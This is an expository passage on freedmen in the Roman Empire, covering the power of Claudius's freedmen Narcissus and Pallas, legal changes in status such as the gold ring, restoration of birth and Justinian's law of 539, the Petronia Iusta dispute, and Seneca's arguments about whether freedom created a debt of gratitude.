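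The rules on who inherited the claim are even harder to explain as compensation. Two former owners of a citizen freedman shared the claim equally, as two brothers of a freeborn man would have, even if one had owned three-quarters of him and the other a quarter. If the claim had been a debt, they would have divided it according to what each had given up, and it would have passed to any heir the patron chose. Roman law treated the property of a dead Junian Latin that way.

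## How did the emperors' freedmen come to hold power?

The first emperors ran the empire's finances and paperwork through their own slaves and freedmen, much as a rich Roman ran his estates. Under Claudius, who ruled from AD 41 to 54, a few of these freedmen became some of the most powerful people in Rome. Their power came from the emperor's trust and daily access to him, so it rarely survived a change of emperor. From the late first century, emperors increasingly gave the top posts to knights.

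### A household that ran an empire

The Roman Republic had no permanent civil service. Most magistrates served for a year and used their own slaves and freedmen to keep accounts and write letters. Augustus also used his own slaves and freedmen, but for life and on a far larger scale. According to his biographer Suetonius, he left a summary of the empire's troops and money when he died, with the names of the slaves and freedmen who could supply the details.

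A household clerk who had kept the same accounts for twenty years knew them better than any senator on a short appointment. He was also safer to trust, because a senator had his own fortune, family and followers, and might want to be emperor himself. A freedman could not normally hold a magistracy or sit in the senate, and no army was likely to proclaim him emperor. He owed his position to one patron, whom he could not accuse of a crime or testify against.

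Freedmen could help decide who ruled. Callistus, a freedman of the emperor Caligula, took part in the plot that killed Caligula in 41 and then worked for Claudius.

The three best-known offices took their titles from the work they did:

| Office | Work | Holder in AD 48 |
|---|---|---|
| *a rationibus* | Revenue and spending | Pallas |
| *ab epistulis* | Official letters, such as those to and from governors | Narcissus |
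| *a libellis* | Petitions to the emperor | Callistus |

Many of the imperial rulings on slaves and patrons started as petitions, so a freedman could be handling other freedmen's requests for help.

### From slave clerk to head of department

Most of the evidence for ordinary careers comes from tombstones. Weaver (1972) based *Familia Caesaris*, his study of the emperor's slaves and freedmen, on more than four thousand inscriptions, mostly short and undated. He found that the imperial household was the most socially mobile group of people born in slavery.

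A capable slave might start as an assistant clerk and become a *dispensator*, a paymaster who handled the emperor's cash. Once freed, he could become a senior record-keeper and perhaps a procurator, an agent who managed imperial property or revenue. Very few went on to run a department in Rome.

A paymaster could be rich while he was still a slave. Musicus Scurranus, a slave of Tiberius, worked for the treasury in Gaul and died on a visit to Rome. Sixteen of his own slaves who were with him, including a doctor, two cooks and three secretaries, put up his tombstone. Legally, they were part of his peculium and belonged to Tiberius.

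Koops reports Weaver's finding that the emperor's slaves normally gained their freedom between the ages of thirty and forty. Thirty was the legal minimum, but an emperor could easily have found good cause to free a useful clerk earlier. The usual wait suggests that he preferred to keep trained men as slaves through their twenties, with the prospect of freedom as an incentive. The finding is based on tombstones, so it may not hold for the emperor's farm workers and miners.

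Callistus rose further than any career recorded on a tombstone would suggest. The philosopher Seneca remembered seeing the former master, who had once put Callistus up for sale among his worthless slaves, standing at Callistus's door and being refused entry.

### Narcissus and the fall of Messalina

In AD 48 Claudius's wife Messalina went through a public wedding with Gaius Silius, a young nobleman who was about to become consul. Tacitus admits that the story sounds incredible but says he took it from what older men had said or written. The emperor's freedmen were alarmed, because a new emperor would have had no reason to keep them.

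Callistus, Pallas and Narcissus first considered privately warning Messalina to give up Silius. Pallas and Callistus then lost their nerve, but Narcissus carried on alone and decided not to warn her.

Claudius was at Ostia, the port of Rome. Narcissus used gifts and promises to persuade two of the emperor's mistresses, Calpurnia and Cleopatra, to tell Claudius about the wedding. Calpurnia told him, Cleopatra confirmed it, and Calpurnia asked him to send for Narcissus. Narcissus told the emperor that the people, the senate and the army had all seen the wedding, and that Silius would hold Rome unless Claudius acted quickly.

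The emperor's party did not trust Geta, who commanded the praetorian guard, the emperor's troops in Rome. Narcissus proposed giving a freedman command for that day, and offered himself. He also got a seat in Claudius's carriage so that two senators travelling with him could not soften him. When Messalina met them on the road and begged to be heard, Narcissus talked over her about Silius and gave Claudius a list of her affairs to read. He had Claudius and Messalina's children sent away before they could reach their father.

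Narcissus then took Claudius to Silius's house to see the imperial heirlooms there, and on to the guards' camp, where Narcissus spoke first. Silius and several others died that day.

Over dinner Claudius relented and sent word that "the poor woman" should come the next day to defend herself. Narcissus hurried out and told the officers on duty that the emperor had ordered her execution. When Claudius heard that she was dead, he called for more wine without asking how she had died. The senate gave Narcissus the insignia of a quaestor, the lowest magistrate with a seat in the senate.

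Narcissus had formal authority over the guard for only one day. Otherwise he relied on controlling whom Claudius saw and what Claudius heard. He had to work fast because one conversation between Claudius and his wife, Messalina, could have ruined his plan. Tacitus thought Messalina would have destroyed Narcissus if she had lived.

### The contest over a new wife

The three freedmen then disagreed about whom Claudius should marry. According to the translation in Lumen Learning's *Annals, Book XII*, Claudius called them together and made each argue his case. Narcissus wanted him to take back Aelia Paetina, a former wife. Callistus preferred Lollia Paulina because she had no children and so would not be jealous of Claudius's. Pallas backed Agrippina, the emperor's niece, because she would bring a grandson of the popular general Germanicus into the family. Claudius married Agrippina, and her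 son became the emperor Nero.

Claudius's marriage to Agrippina made Pallas the leading freedman and gave Narcissus a dangerous enemy. When a tunnel built to drain the Fucine Lake proved faulty, Agrippina accused Narcissus, who had overseen the work, of greed and fraud. He replied by attacking her ambition. In Kline's translation of Tacitus, Narcissus later told friends that he was doomed whether Nero or Claudius's own son Britannicus came to power. Agrippina, Nero's mother, hated him, and he had brought about the death of Britannicus's mother.

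Claudius died in October 54. Narcissus was soon in prison, where harsh treatment drove him to suicide. Nero had not wanted this, but he was sixteen and his mother had more influence.

### Pallas and the senate's fifteen million

Pallas had been a slave of Claudius's mother, Antonia. The Jewish historian Josephus says that while he was still a slave, he carried a secret letter warning Tiberius of a plot. His full name, Marcus Antonius Pallas, shows that he was Antonia's freedman rather than Claudius's, so Claudius became his patron by inheritance.

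In AD 52 the senate decided that a free woman who lived with someone else's slave would become a slave herself if the owner had not known, and would count as a freedwoman if he had consented. Claudius announced that the proposal was the idea of Pallas, a former slave. The emperor stood to gain from it, because many of his own slaves had free partners.

The senate voted Pallas fifteen million sesterces and the insignia of a praetor, a much higher rank than Narcissus had received. One senator, Cornelius Scipio, also proposed thanking him publicly as a descendant of Greek kings who was willing to serve the emperor. Claudius replied that Pallas would accept the honor but not the money, and would go on living in his former poverty. According to Tacitus, Pallas was worth 300 million sesterces, twenty times the sum he declined. Claudius had just removed senators who were too poor to keep their rank.

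About fifty-five years later, Pliny the Younger passed Pallas's tomb outside Rome. Its inscription, translated by McNamara (2021) in *Pliny, Tacitus and the Monuments of Pallas*, recorded that the senate had honored Pallas "for his loyalty and duty towards his patrons." Pallas thus presented himself as an ideal freedman. Pliny called him filth and a scoundrel, then looked up the senate's records and wrote a longer and angrier letter. He wrote that he was ashamed of the senate, as if he had lived in those times himself.

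Nero disliked Pallas's arrogance and dismissed him in 55 to weaken Agrippina. Pallas left on unusually favorable terms, under which nobody would investigate his conduct in office and his accounts with the state would count as settled.

Later that year an accuser charged Pallas with plotting to replace Nero and named some of Pallas's freedmen as accomplices. Pallas answered that at home he gave orders only by a nod or a gesture, or in writing if he had to explain more, to avoid speaking to his freedmen. The court found him innocent, though Tacitus says people were more offended by his arrogance than pleased by his innocence. The accuser was exiled, as the version printed by Classical Wisdom correctly has it. Kline's translation mistakenly has Pallas banished.

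Pallas died in 62. Tacitus reports the belief that Nero poisoned him because Pallas had lived too long and still held on to his money.

### The father of Claudius Etruscus

Some powerful freedmen never became notorious. The best example is the father of Claudius Etruscus, who was a rich patron of poets. The sources do not give the father's name, and most of what historians know about him comes from a poem that Statius wrote to console his son.

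He was born in Smyrna, in what is now western Turkey, and came to the palace as a slave. Tiberius freed him, Caligula took him on a journey north, and Claudius promoted him. He married a woman whose brother had been consul and eventually took charge of the imperial finances. Statius describes him estimating what came in from Spanish gold mines and African harvests, and what the emperor had to spend on legions, aqueducts and roads. Vespasian made him a knight.

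He worked under ten emperors, from Tiberius to Domitian, including four in the civil wars of 68–69. He survived partly because each new emperor needed someone who understood the accounts. He also seems to have avoided the quarrels over wives and heirs that made Narcissus and Pallas their enemies.

Even so, Domitian banished him from Rome when he was about eighty. Statius is vague about the reason, suggesting that he may have made a mistake or run out of luck. Domitian let him return after about seven years, and he died at nearly ninety. Statius would hardly have recorded a scandal, since he was writing for the man's grieving son while Domitian still ruled, but no other surviving writer accuses the man of anything either.

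### Who controlled whom?

An emperor could not read every letter or check every account, so he depended on the freedmen who decided what reached him. They could sell access, delay a request or choose when to raise it. Senators understood this power, and one of them, Lucius Vitellius, kept gold images of Claudius's freedmen Narcissus and Pallas among his household gods, according to Suetonius.

The emperor had the stronger position if he chose to use it. He could dismiss a freedman without giving a reason, as Nero did with Pallas, or have him killed. As patron he also had a claim on the estate. If Pallas had died worth 300 million sesterces, leaving a will and no more than one child, his patron would have been due half, or 150 million. Whatever a freedman made from his post might therefore eventually return to the emperor, which may be one reason emperors tolerated such fortunes, though it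 also gave an emperor who did not want to wait a motive to kill him.

The emperor's control was weakest when he was frightened, badly informed or reluctant to decide, as Claudius was in 48, according to Tacitus. A freedman had little protection if the emperor turned against him, or if the emperor died and the freedman's enemies took over. Narcissus kept his power for six years after Messalina's death but lost it almost at once when Claudius died.

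### How far can the senators' accounts be trusted?

Tacitus and Pliny were both senators, and the freedmen had taken influence that senators thought belonged to them. Tacitus complains that Claudius raised the freedmen who managed his private affairs to the level of himself and the law. He says this while discussing a decree of AD 53 that gave the judgments of the emperor's procurators the same force as the emperor's own. But many procurators were knights, so the decree did not benefit only freedmen.

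Mouritsen criticizes modern historians for accepting this hostility at face value, and points out that Pliny could be generous about freedmen, as he was in his plea to Sabinianus. In Pallas's case, he was angry that senators had humbled themselves before a former slave. McNamara notes that Pallas could do nothing right by Pliny's standards, since taking the money would have looked just as bad as refusing it.

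McNamara also shows that Pliny names none of the senators, which lets him condemn the whole body, while Tacitus names Barea Soranus, who proposed giving Pallas the money. Elsewhere Tacitus praises Soranus as virtue itself. Pliny's uncle, the elder Pliny, wrote that Soranus had acted on Agrippina's orders. If so, the vote is better evidence of Agrippina's power than of Pallas's.

The honors are certain, because Pliny copied them from the tomb and the senate's records. The figure of 300 million is less certain, because Tacitus does not give its source. The claim that Claudius's freedmen controlled him is the weakest part of the story. An emperor who makes three advisers argue in front of him and then picks one proposal may only be taking advice. The account of Messalina's last night also suited Claudius, because it made Narcissus responsible for killing the mother of the emperor's children.

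### Why knights took over

Vitellius, who ruled for a few months in 69, gave knights the posts that freedmen had usually held. Domitian divided some of the highest offices between knights and freedmen. The knight Titinius Capito handled official letters for Domitian, Nerva and Trajan, and by Hadrian's reign (117–138) knights normally ran the main departments.

No ancient writer fully explains the change, but the freedmen's reputation must have been part of it. A senator could ask a favor of a knight with less embarrassment than of a freedman. Trajan also wanted to show that he was a different kind of ruler. When some heirs hesitated to prosecute his freedman Eurythmus for forging part of a will, he told them, "He is not Polyclitus, nor am I Nero," referring to one of Nero's powerful freedmen.

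The work had also changed. Running the empire's finances could no longer plausibly be called a household task, and a public official needed public standing. Knights were often well educated, and Augustus had already trusted them to govern Egypt and command the guard. They depended on the emperor for promotion and, in this period, were less likely than senators to become rivals for the throne. But the emperor gave up some control by appointing them, because he had no patron's claim on their estates and could not prosecute them for ingratitude, as he could a freedman.

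When emperors appointed knights to the great offices, freedmen stayed on as deputies, accountants and junior procurators. The change made little difference in the emperor's private rooms, which freedmen still ran. In the 180s Cleander, a former slave who had become chamberlain to the emperor Commodus, sold so many appointments that Rome had twenty-five consuls in a single year. In 190 a crowd blamed him for a grain shortage, and Commodus had him killed to calm them.

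## Could the status of freedman be erased?

The senate gave Pallas the insignia of a praetor, but he could not have served as one, because he was a freedman. A freed slave normally kept that status for life, although his children were freeborn if their mother was free. Only the emperor could change it. If he granted a freedman the gold ring, the man ranked as freeborn, but his patron kept his rights over him. Another grant, restoration of birth, also ended the patron's rights. In 539 Justinian gave both grants to every slave freed from then on, but let patrons keep their rights unless they chose to give them up.

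### What a freedman could not do

Even as a Roman citizen, a freedman could not be a magistrate or senator at Rome, or a magistrate or council member in other towns. The legions did not normally accept freedmen. The lex Visellia of AD 24 made it an offense for a freedman to take a post reserved for the freeborn. To benefit from rich freedmen's money, many towns still let them serve as *Augustales*, members of a board connected with the worship of the emperor. The *Augustales* often paid for games and public works.

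Gaius defines freed people as "those manumitted from lawful slavery," in a translation quoted in *'The mourning was very good'* (Carroll, 2011). Neither money nor time could change a past in lawful slavery. But the word "lawful" allowed one exception, for a freeborn man who was wrongly held as a slave and then released. According to Justinian's textbook, he had never stopped being freeborn, so he was not a freedman.

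### Freeborn children

The same textbook counts a child as freeborn if both parents were former slaves, or if the mother was free and the father was a slave or unknown. In an epitaph from Pompeii, Marcus Petacius Dasius is "freedman of Marcus," but his son Severus is "son of Marcus" and has a voting tribe, which marked him as freeborn.

A freedman's son could hold the town offices closed to his father. After an earthquake at Pompeii, six-year-old Numerius Popidius Celsinus rebuilt the temple of Isis, and the town council made him a member without charge. His father, almost certainly a freedman, must have paid for the temple and put his son's name on it.

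The highest ranks took longer to reach. According to Pliny the Elder, from AD 23 a knight had to be freeborn and have a freeborn father and paternal grandfather. A freedman's great-grandson was therefore the first in the family who could qualify, though emperors made exceptions.

### Horace and his father

The poet Horace was born in 65 BC, the son of a freedman who collected money at auctions and owned a small farm. His father took him to Rome, gave him the education of a senator's son and went with him to his lessons. In 42 BC Horace served as a military tribune, a senior officer, in the army of Brutus, one of Caesar's assassins.

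In one of his *Satires* (1.6), Horace complains that everyone criticizes him for being a freedman's son. People had resented his military command and now resented his friendship with Maecenas, a rich adviser of the future emperor Augustus. Horace says that any man who puts on a senator's stripe hears people ask who his father was. He imagines a censor, the magistrate who revised the list of senators, removing him because his father was not freeborn. He praises Maecenas for not caring about a man's parents as long as the man himself was freeborn, as Horace was.

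Horace may have exaggerated the hostility, because he wanted to please Maecenas and turn an insult to his own credit. But the poem would have made little sense unless readers already knew the insult.

Mouritsen argues that Roman worries about freedmen were mainly moral rather than economic. He writes of a "stain of slavery," which would explain why wealth did not remove the stigma and why a son who had never been a slave could inherit it. Some modern historians adopted the idea. Mouritsen quotes Mary Gordon, who wrote in 1927 of a "moral taint" that would cling to the descendants of freedmen.

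### The gold ring

An emperor could grant a freedman the right to wear a gold ring, the badge of the knights. The freedman then counted as freeborn and could hold posts that the lex Visellia otherwise closed to him. Women could receive the same right.

The patron kept all his legal claims after his freedman received the ring. In Scott's translation, Paul writes that the wearer counted as freeborn even though his patron could still inherit from him, and Ulpian cites a rescript of Hadrian to the same effect. Suppose a childless freedman with 240,000 sesterces received the ring and joined his town council. If he left everything to a friend, his patron could still claim half, or 120,000 sesterces.

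The freedman also kept some benefits of his old status. Papinian held that a man who shared a legacy of regular support with others did not lose his share when the emperor gave him the ring.

Commodus took the ring away from freedmen who had obtained it without their patrons' knowledge or consent. The ring did not reduce a patron's rights, but a freedman who had it could outrank the man who had freed him, so Commodus was probably protecting patrons' dignity.

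### Restoration of birth

Restoration of birth (*natalium restitutio*) put a freedman in the position of someone who had never suffered the disgrace of slavery, Modestinus wrote. He no longer had a patron, so nobody could claim his estate as his patron.

A man born a slave had no free birth for the emperor to restore. Marcian answered that the emperor restored him to the birth "to which all men originally are entitled," not to his own. The jurists believed that slavery was a human invention. According to Justinian's textbook, *Imperatoris Iustiniani Institutiones*, wars had led to captivity and slavery, which were contrary to natural law because everyone was originally born free under that law. This reasoning logically applied to every slave in the empire, but the jurists used it only for a freedman whom the emperor had chosen to favor, normally with his patron's agreement.

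Marcian says that emperors did not usually restore anyone without the patron's consent, while Modestinus treats consent as a requirement. Paul also required the consent of the patron's son, because the grant would wrong him as much as his father. The patron in the example above would probably have given up 120,000 sesterces by agreeing, so he had good reason to refuse or to ask for something in return, though the jurists do not mention payment for consent.

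A freedman might try to avoid the need for consent by telling the emperor that he had been born free. Ulpian held that he gained nothing by this if his mother turned out to have been a slave. A court ruling that he was freeborn could also be overturned. Papinian discussed a freedman who gave up his gold ring before winning such a ruling. The ruling was overturned within five years, and he did not get the ring back.

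### Was Petronia Iusta born free?

Eighteen documents on wax tablets from Herculaneum preserve part of a dispute over one woman's birth. Metzger (2000), in *The Case of Petronia Iusta*, dates the case to AD 74–75, though previous editors dated it a year later. He warns that the tablets do not establish who sued whom, why, or who won.

Petronius Stephanus and his wife, Calatoria Themis, had freed a slave called Vitalis. Vitalis's daughter Iusta then lived in the couple's house until Vitalis paid for the girl's upkeep and took her back. By the time of the lawsuit, Vitalis and Stephanus had probably died.

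On the usual view, Iusta claimed that she was freeborn because she was born after her mother's manumission. Themis replied that Iusta was born earlier, as a slave, and was now Themis's freedwoman. Barron (2025), in *An oath sworn in Herculaneum by the genius of Vespasian*, points out that the dispute was about facts rather than law. She adds that Iusta, being illegitimate, would have had no birth certificate.

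Seven witness statements survive. Igimi (2024), in *ユスタ事件再考*, prints the Latin, which is badly damaged in places.

| Witness | What he swore | His conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Vinicius Proculus, and probably Julius Sabinus | Just before freeing Vitalis, Stephanus said that she was the only one they had | Freeborn |
| Arrius Manceps and Tamudius Optatus | When Vitalis was arguing about her daughter, Stephanus asked why she begrudged the girl, since they were treating her as a daughter | Freeborn |
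| Petronius Telesphorus, a fellow freedman of Vitalis | He had negotiated the girl's return in exchange for the cost of her upkeep | Freeborn |
| Vibidius Ampliatus | He had always been close to the household, and was present at an event that is now unclear | Freedwoman of Themis |
| Calatorius Marullus | Themis had freed the girl as well as him | Freedwoman of Themis |

None of these men says when Iusta was born. Proculus and Sabinus come closest, if Stephanus meant that Vitalis had no child when he freed her. But he might have meant that she was their only slave, and editors have had to restore much of the sentence.

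Stephanus's question to Vitalis also suggests that Iusta was free. An owner had no need to persuade a slave girl's mother to let him keep her. But Stephanus might have spoken the same way about a child he had already freed. Marullus gives the most direct evidence against Iusta, but he was Themis's freedman and may have wanted to please her.

If Iusta was freeborn, she had no patron. If she was Themis's freedwoman, Themis had a patroness's claims on her respect and her estate. If Themis had freed her informally, Iusta was a Junian Latin, not a Roman citizen.

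Even Iusta's name depended on the result. The tablets use cautious wording, calling her the woman "who says she is Petronia Iusta, daughter of Spurius." Yoshihara (2025) explains in *書評* that a freedwoman of Themis would have been named Calatoria Iusta.

The magistrates at Herculaneum had no power to decide the case. Themis therefore promised to appear before the urban praetor at Rome on 3 December, or pay 1,000 sesterces, but the court did not sit that day. The last dated tablet, from the following March, apparently postponed the matter for another year. At least eighteen months had already passed since the first promise to appear, and no judgment survives.

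The usual view does not explain why Telesphorus, who was Themis's legal guardian when she promised to appear, testified that Iusta was freeborn. Igimi (2023), in *Pro Calatoria Themide*, suggests that historians have reversed the two women's positions. In her reconstruction, Stephanus had left lifelong support to his freed slaves through a trust. Iusta claimed a share as one of them, and Themis answered that Iusta was freeborn and so had no right to it.

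All seven statements would then have helped Themis, because Stephanus could not have freed Iusta if she was freeborn or if Themis had freed her. Igimi compares a case in which a woman left support to all her freedmen. Scaevola held that a man she had not personally freed could also benefit, but only if she had supported him while she was alive. Telesphorus's evidence would have answered that argument by showing that Vitalis had paid for Iusta's upkeep.

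This explains Telesphorus well, but no tablet mentions a trust in Stephanus's will. Yoshihara finds the new approach persuasive on that point, but he doubts how far the payment for Iusta's upkeep can be linked to such a trust. He also asks whether the support was worth the cost of a lawsuit. The usual view better explains the name "daughter of Spurius," which sounds like a claim to free birth, although Igimi disputes this. It can also explain Telesphorus, since his role as guardian was probably a formality and he may simply have told the truth about a girl whose mother he knew.

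### Justinian's law of 539

Justinian made disputes of this kind much less important for people freed in the future. *The Novels, LXXVIII* (Scott, 1932) translates the law, which Justinian issued after completing his Code. It let everyone freed from then on wear the gold ring and count as freeborn without petitioning the emperor. Justinian said he had already been granting both privileges to everyone who asked, and that the requests caused harm and too much formality.

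The law also helped families that had begun in slavery. A man of any rank could now marry a freedwoman if he drew up a marriage contract. If a man had children with his own slave, then freed her and married her with such a contract, the children became free without separate manumission and could inherit from him.

Patrons kept their rights unless they gave them up when they freed the slave, or a trust released the freed person. A slave freed in 540 therefore had the title of someone restored to free birth, but was no better off in relation to his patron than someone who had only the gold ring. If he died childless with 240 gold pieces and left his patron out of his will, the patron could still claim 80 of them under the law of 531.

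Justinian feared that owners would be less willing to free slaves if they lost their rights as patrons. His fear was reasonable, because under the old rules a patron could refuse to consent to a restoration of birth, and a law that automatically ended every patron's rights would have removed that choice.

Justinian defended keeping re-enslavement as a penalty for ingratitude by arguing that even a freeborn person who was ungrateful to a donor could lose the gift. He promised that freed people who sincerely respected their patrons would "always remain freeborn," a condition that people born free did not have to meet.

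## Was freedom a gift that had to be repaid?

Roman jurists regarded freedom as a favor that the freed person had to repay. The philosopher Seneca argued that courts should not enforce gratitude, that a slave could do his master a favor, and that children could give their parents something greater than the life their parents gave them. He did not apply these arguments to freedmen, but they weaken many of a former master's claims. Modern historians disagree about whether those claims mainly exploited former slaves or helped them join Roman society.

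### The favor

In a passage Perry translates, the jurist Servius discussed patrons' harsh demands and called the move from slavery to Roman citizenship *tam grande beneficium*, "so great a benefit." Ulpian quoted him while discussing the praetor's limits on those demands, so Ulpian did not think the favor justified everything a patron might ask, though neither jurist questioned that freedom was a favor.

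Seneca's *On Benefits*, written between about AD 56 and 64, is the only complete surviving ancient work on gift exchange. In Basore's translation, *Seneca's Essays Volume III*, Seneca defines a benefit as a willing act of goodwill that brings joy to giver and receiver. The money or office that changes hands is only a sign of it. By this definition, an owner who freed a slave out of affection gave him a benefit, but one who freed him only so that the state would feed him did not.

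Seneca was one of Nero's closest advisers in AD 56, when the senate debated re-enslaving ungrateful freedmen. He must have known about the issue, but he does not mention it in *On Benefits*. Any implications of his arguments for freedmen must therefore be inferred from what he wrote about slaves, children and ordinary gifts.

### Should a court enforce gratitude?

Seneca claims that everyone condemns ingratitude but that only the Macedonians let people prosecute it. *The Cost of Ingratitude* points out that this was not quite true, because Roman patrons could accuse their freedmen of it. The legal historian Manlio Sargenti thought that the lex Aelia Sentia of AD 4 had only restated the freedman's duty, and that a real accusation developed in the third century. If so, Seneca was nearly right about his own time. Bisio (2022) disagrees, because Paul writes that under this statute a patron's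 son could accuse his father's freedman if he was his father's direct heir, but not if he had only inherited from that heir. The statute probably created the accusation, since it settled who could bring it.

Seneca's main argument is that a giver who can sue for a return has made a loan. Someone who repays because he must deserves no more praise than a man who pays a bill, and Seneca sees nothing admirable in gratitude that a person could not safely withhold.

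He also thinks that no judge could decide such cases. Two people might give the same sum, though one is rich and the other gives up his whole inheritance. A gift loses its value if the giver grumbles or delays. Gratitude has no due date, and many favors have no witnesses. If someone is ungrateful to the man who saved his life, any penalty short of death would be unjust, but death would be inhuman.

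These practical objections are weaker when the accused is a freedman. Manumission often had witnesses, and a court could establish whether a freedman had hit his patron or refused him support. But the court could punish a blow without knowing whether the freedman was grateful. Where the charge was only a lack of proper respect, Seneca's complaint about vagueness applies in full.

Seneca allows that parents have special authority over their children, because society needs people to raise children and parents cannot choose the child they get. He would tell any other giver to choose someone deserving, adding that "you have only yourself to blame if you have been deceived." An owner could watch a slave for years before freeing him, so the argument from lack of choice does not cover patrons. The senators who opposed re-enslavement in AD 56 made much the same point when they told owners to choose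 carefully.

Some people objected that without a legal remedy, givers would give less. Seneca replied that benefits would be fewer but more genuine, and saw no harm in that. This is a poor answer for manumission, where more careful giving means not that friends receive less money but that people remain slaves. Justinian had this danger in mind when he let patrons keep their rights in 539.

### Could a slave do his master a favor?

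Some philosophers held that only a stranger could give a benefit, because a stranger could not be blamed for doing nothing. A son or wife who helped was performing a duty, and a slave was merely supplying a service, because he could not refuse.

Seneca argues that a slave can do his master a favor even though he cannot safely refuse him, just as a subject can do his king a favor and a soldier his general. An opponent could accept this and still say that obeying an order is never a favor. Seneca's better argument is that a master cannot command everything. A slave has to do his ordinary work, but he acts by choice when he does more than anyone could require. Likewise, a master owes his slave food and clothing but does him a favor if he gives him a gentleman's education.

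Seneca supports this with stories:

- Two slaves deserted to the army besieging Grumentum, in southern Italy. When the town fell, they ran to their old house and drove their mistress out, telling the soldiers that she had been cruel and they were taking her to be punished. They hid her until the danger had passed, and she freed them both.
- Domitius, trapped in Corfinium by Caesar's army, ordered his slave doctor to poison him. The doctor gave him a harmless drink instead, and Caesar later spared him.
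- A senator called Rufus said at dinner that he hoped Augustus would not return safely from a journey. The next morning his slave told him what he had said while drunk and urged him to confess before anyone informed on him. Augustus forgave him and gave him money.

All three examples fit Seneca's argument. The slaves at Grumentum had already escaped, the doctor disobeyed an order, and nobody had told Rufus's slave to give advice. But such acts were unusual. Seneca treats nursing a sick master or working hard on his farm as ordinary service, so most slaves who earned their freedom by years of good work would not have put their master in their debt.

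Long (2019), in *Seneca on Human Rights in De Beneficiis 3*, explains that a master who accepts a slave's benefit has a duty to repay it. The master could refuse it, though hardly when his life was in danger. Long also finds a difficulty in the argument, because Seneca defines a benefit as something that gives joy, and a proud master might feel none at owing his life to a slave. Elsewhere Seneca says the test is whether the person ought to feel joy. That would solve the problem, but Long concludes that Seneca never settles the question.

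If a slave had already saved his master's life, his freedom repaid that favor and did not create a new debt. Rufus freed the slave who had warned him, and Seneca jokes that he did not do it for nothing, since Augustus, in the older translation of *On Benefits*, "had already paid him the price of the slave's liberty."

*The mind of the slave* (Giannella 2014) compares Seneca's examples with the past services to a master that jurists accepted as grounds for freeing a slave early. The jurists therefore treated freedom as a reward. But a slave who earned freedom this way still owed his patron respect, and the patron kept a claim on his estate.

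### Could a child give more than life?

Seneca next argues that a son can outdo his father, even though he could have given nothing without him. Things often outgrow their origins, he says; the Rhine, for example, is small at its source. Seneca could not have had his career without the nurse who fed him, yet nobody would value her milk above everything he achieved. If the first cause deserved all the credit, the credit would go to some unknown ancestor, not to the father.

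Seneca argues that a son can give his father more than he received, even though everything the son does depends on having been born. A baby does not know that it is receiving life and has no need of it before it exists, while a father whose son rescues him fears death and knows what he stands to lose. The young Scipio, later a famous general, rode into the enemy's ranks to save his father, defended him in court and made him rich. Seneca adds that parents have children for pleasure, for the family name or for the legal rewards, not for the sake of a child they have never met.

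The comparison favors the son partly because Seneca makes the father's gift so small. When someone objects that a father also feeds his son, Seneca replies that a father whose son supports him gets pleasure as well as food. But an infant would die without food, and Seneca himself judges gifts by need, so years of feeding a child should count for a great deal.

Seneca thinks a son who outdoes his father still owes him respect. He imagines such a son saying that he obeyed his parents in everything, even when they were harsh. If the argument carries over to freedmen, a freedman could repay his patron many times over and might still owe him respect.

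### Was a patron like a parent?

Roman jurists compared patrons with parents, and a freedman did start his legal life with his patron's name and no legal relatives. If a gift is measured by the recipient's need for it, as Seneca proposed, freedom looks like a greater gift than life. A slave knew what freedom was and could spend decades hoping for it, whereas an unborn child cannot want life. In this respect, freeing a slave was more like a son's rescue of his father than like fathering a child.

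The comparison gives less support to the patron's claim on the estate. A patron who claimed half of it might argue that the freedman could have earned none of it for himself as a slave. The father makes the same argument, and Seneca replies that a man's achievements come from his own powers and will. The patron would have a better case if he had also lent the freedman money or taught him a trade, because then he would have helped with the work itself.

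Seneca also thought that parents who gave a child only life had given very little. A patron who freed a sick old slave and then refused to feed him had arguably given very little too.

The most important difference between a master who frees a slave and parents who give a child life is that the master had first withheld that freedom, often for many years, while parents do not first deprive their child of life.

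### Gratitude for ending a wrong

Seneca's closest discussion of this problem concerns Brutus, whose life Caesar spared after defeating his side in the civil war. Seneca thought Brutus was right to accept but did not have to regard Caesar as a father. Caesar had given him "not a benefit, but quarter," because Caesar had gained the power to spare him by doing wrong.

One could say the same of a master who stopped using his power over a slave. Seneca did not draw that conclusion, and a Roman owner would have replied that he had legal title to his slave, whereas Caesar took power unlawfully. The jurists admitted that slavery was contrary to natural law but still treated that title as valid.

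Someone who denies that owners had a rightful claim to their slaves can object that freedom was not a gift, but the strength of that objection depends on what the owner had done. An owner who bought a captive from a dealer and soon freed him had spent his own money to end someone else's wrong, like someone paying a ransom. An owner who had used a slave's labor for thirty years was ending his own wrong. Seneca held that an injury after a benefit could outweigh it, and that the person who had received both should compare them. If injuries before the benefit also count, the slave freed after thirty years might owe his former owner nothing.

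Seneca wrote that nobody becomes obligated by accepting something he could not refuse, such as a gift from a tyrant or a pirate. A slave could refuse freedom only by remaining a slave, so his agreement to the master's terms did not show that he accepted them willingly.

### Gratitude for something paid for

In book 6, Seneca distinguishes a benefit from a trade. A dealer who feeds his captives well to raise their price does them no favor. A man who buys grain does not owe his life to the merchant, even if he would have starved without it.

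Seneca then imagines someone who can win public office only by ransoming ten captives. If there are many captives, those he picks owe him something, because he could have picked others. If he draws lots, the winners owe him a little for including them. If there are only ten, none of them owes him anything. On this reasoning, a slave who paid full price for his freedom owed no gratitude for the freedom itself, but might owe some if his master had chosen him over others who could also pay.

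Seneca thought some doctors and teachers deserve gratitude even after they are paid, because they give more care than their fee covers. A slave who had paid for his freedom might likewise feel grateful to a master who had taught him or looked after him.

A Roman master could reply that freedom was a favor even when the slave paid for it, as Marcellus held, because the master could have taken the slave's savings and kept him enslaved. This reply assumes that the master was entitled to everything the slave earned. Anyone who thinks the slave had a moral right to his earnings will conclude that he paid for his freedom, possibly more than once.

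### Gratitude under threat

Seneca also explains why accepting a favor is riskier than accepting a loan. A borrower is free of the lender once he repays the loan, but someone who accepts a favor remains tied to the giver even after returning it, because their friendship continues. Seneca therefore advises choosing benefactors more carefully than creditors.

A freedman's promised days of labor were like a loan, because he could count them and finish them. His duty of respect lasted for life, as friendship can, but a court could punish him for breaking it, and he had not been free to choose the person he owed it to. This is the strongest of the three objections, because it applies even if the master had a good title, took no money and acted out of kindness.

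A defender of the law could answer that it required only decent behavior and support for a patron in need, and left it to the freedman whether to feel grateful. That would justify a duty to feed a starving patron, but not taking away a freedman's freedom for rudeness, which later emperors allowed.

### Exploitation or exchange?

Koops repeats a question that Keith Hopkins asked in 1978: "Why did the Romans free so many slaves?" Hopkins argued that manumission strengthened slavery, because the hope of freedom made slaves work harder and the price they paid for it let owners buy younger replacements.

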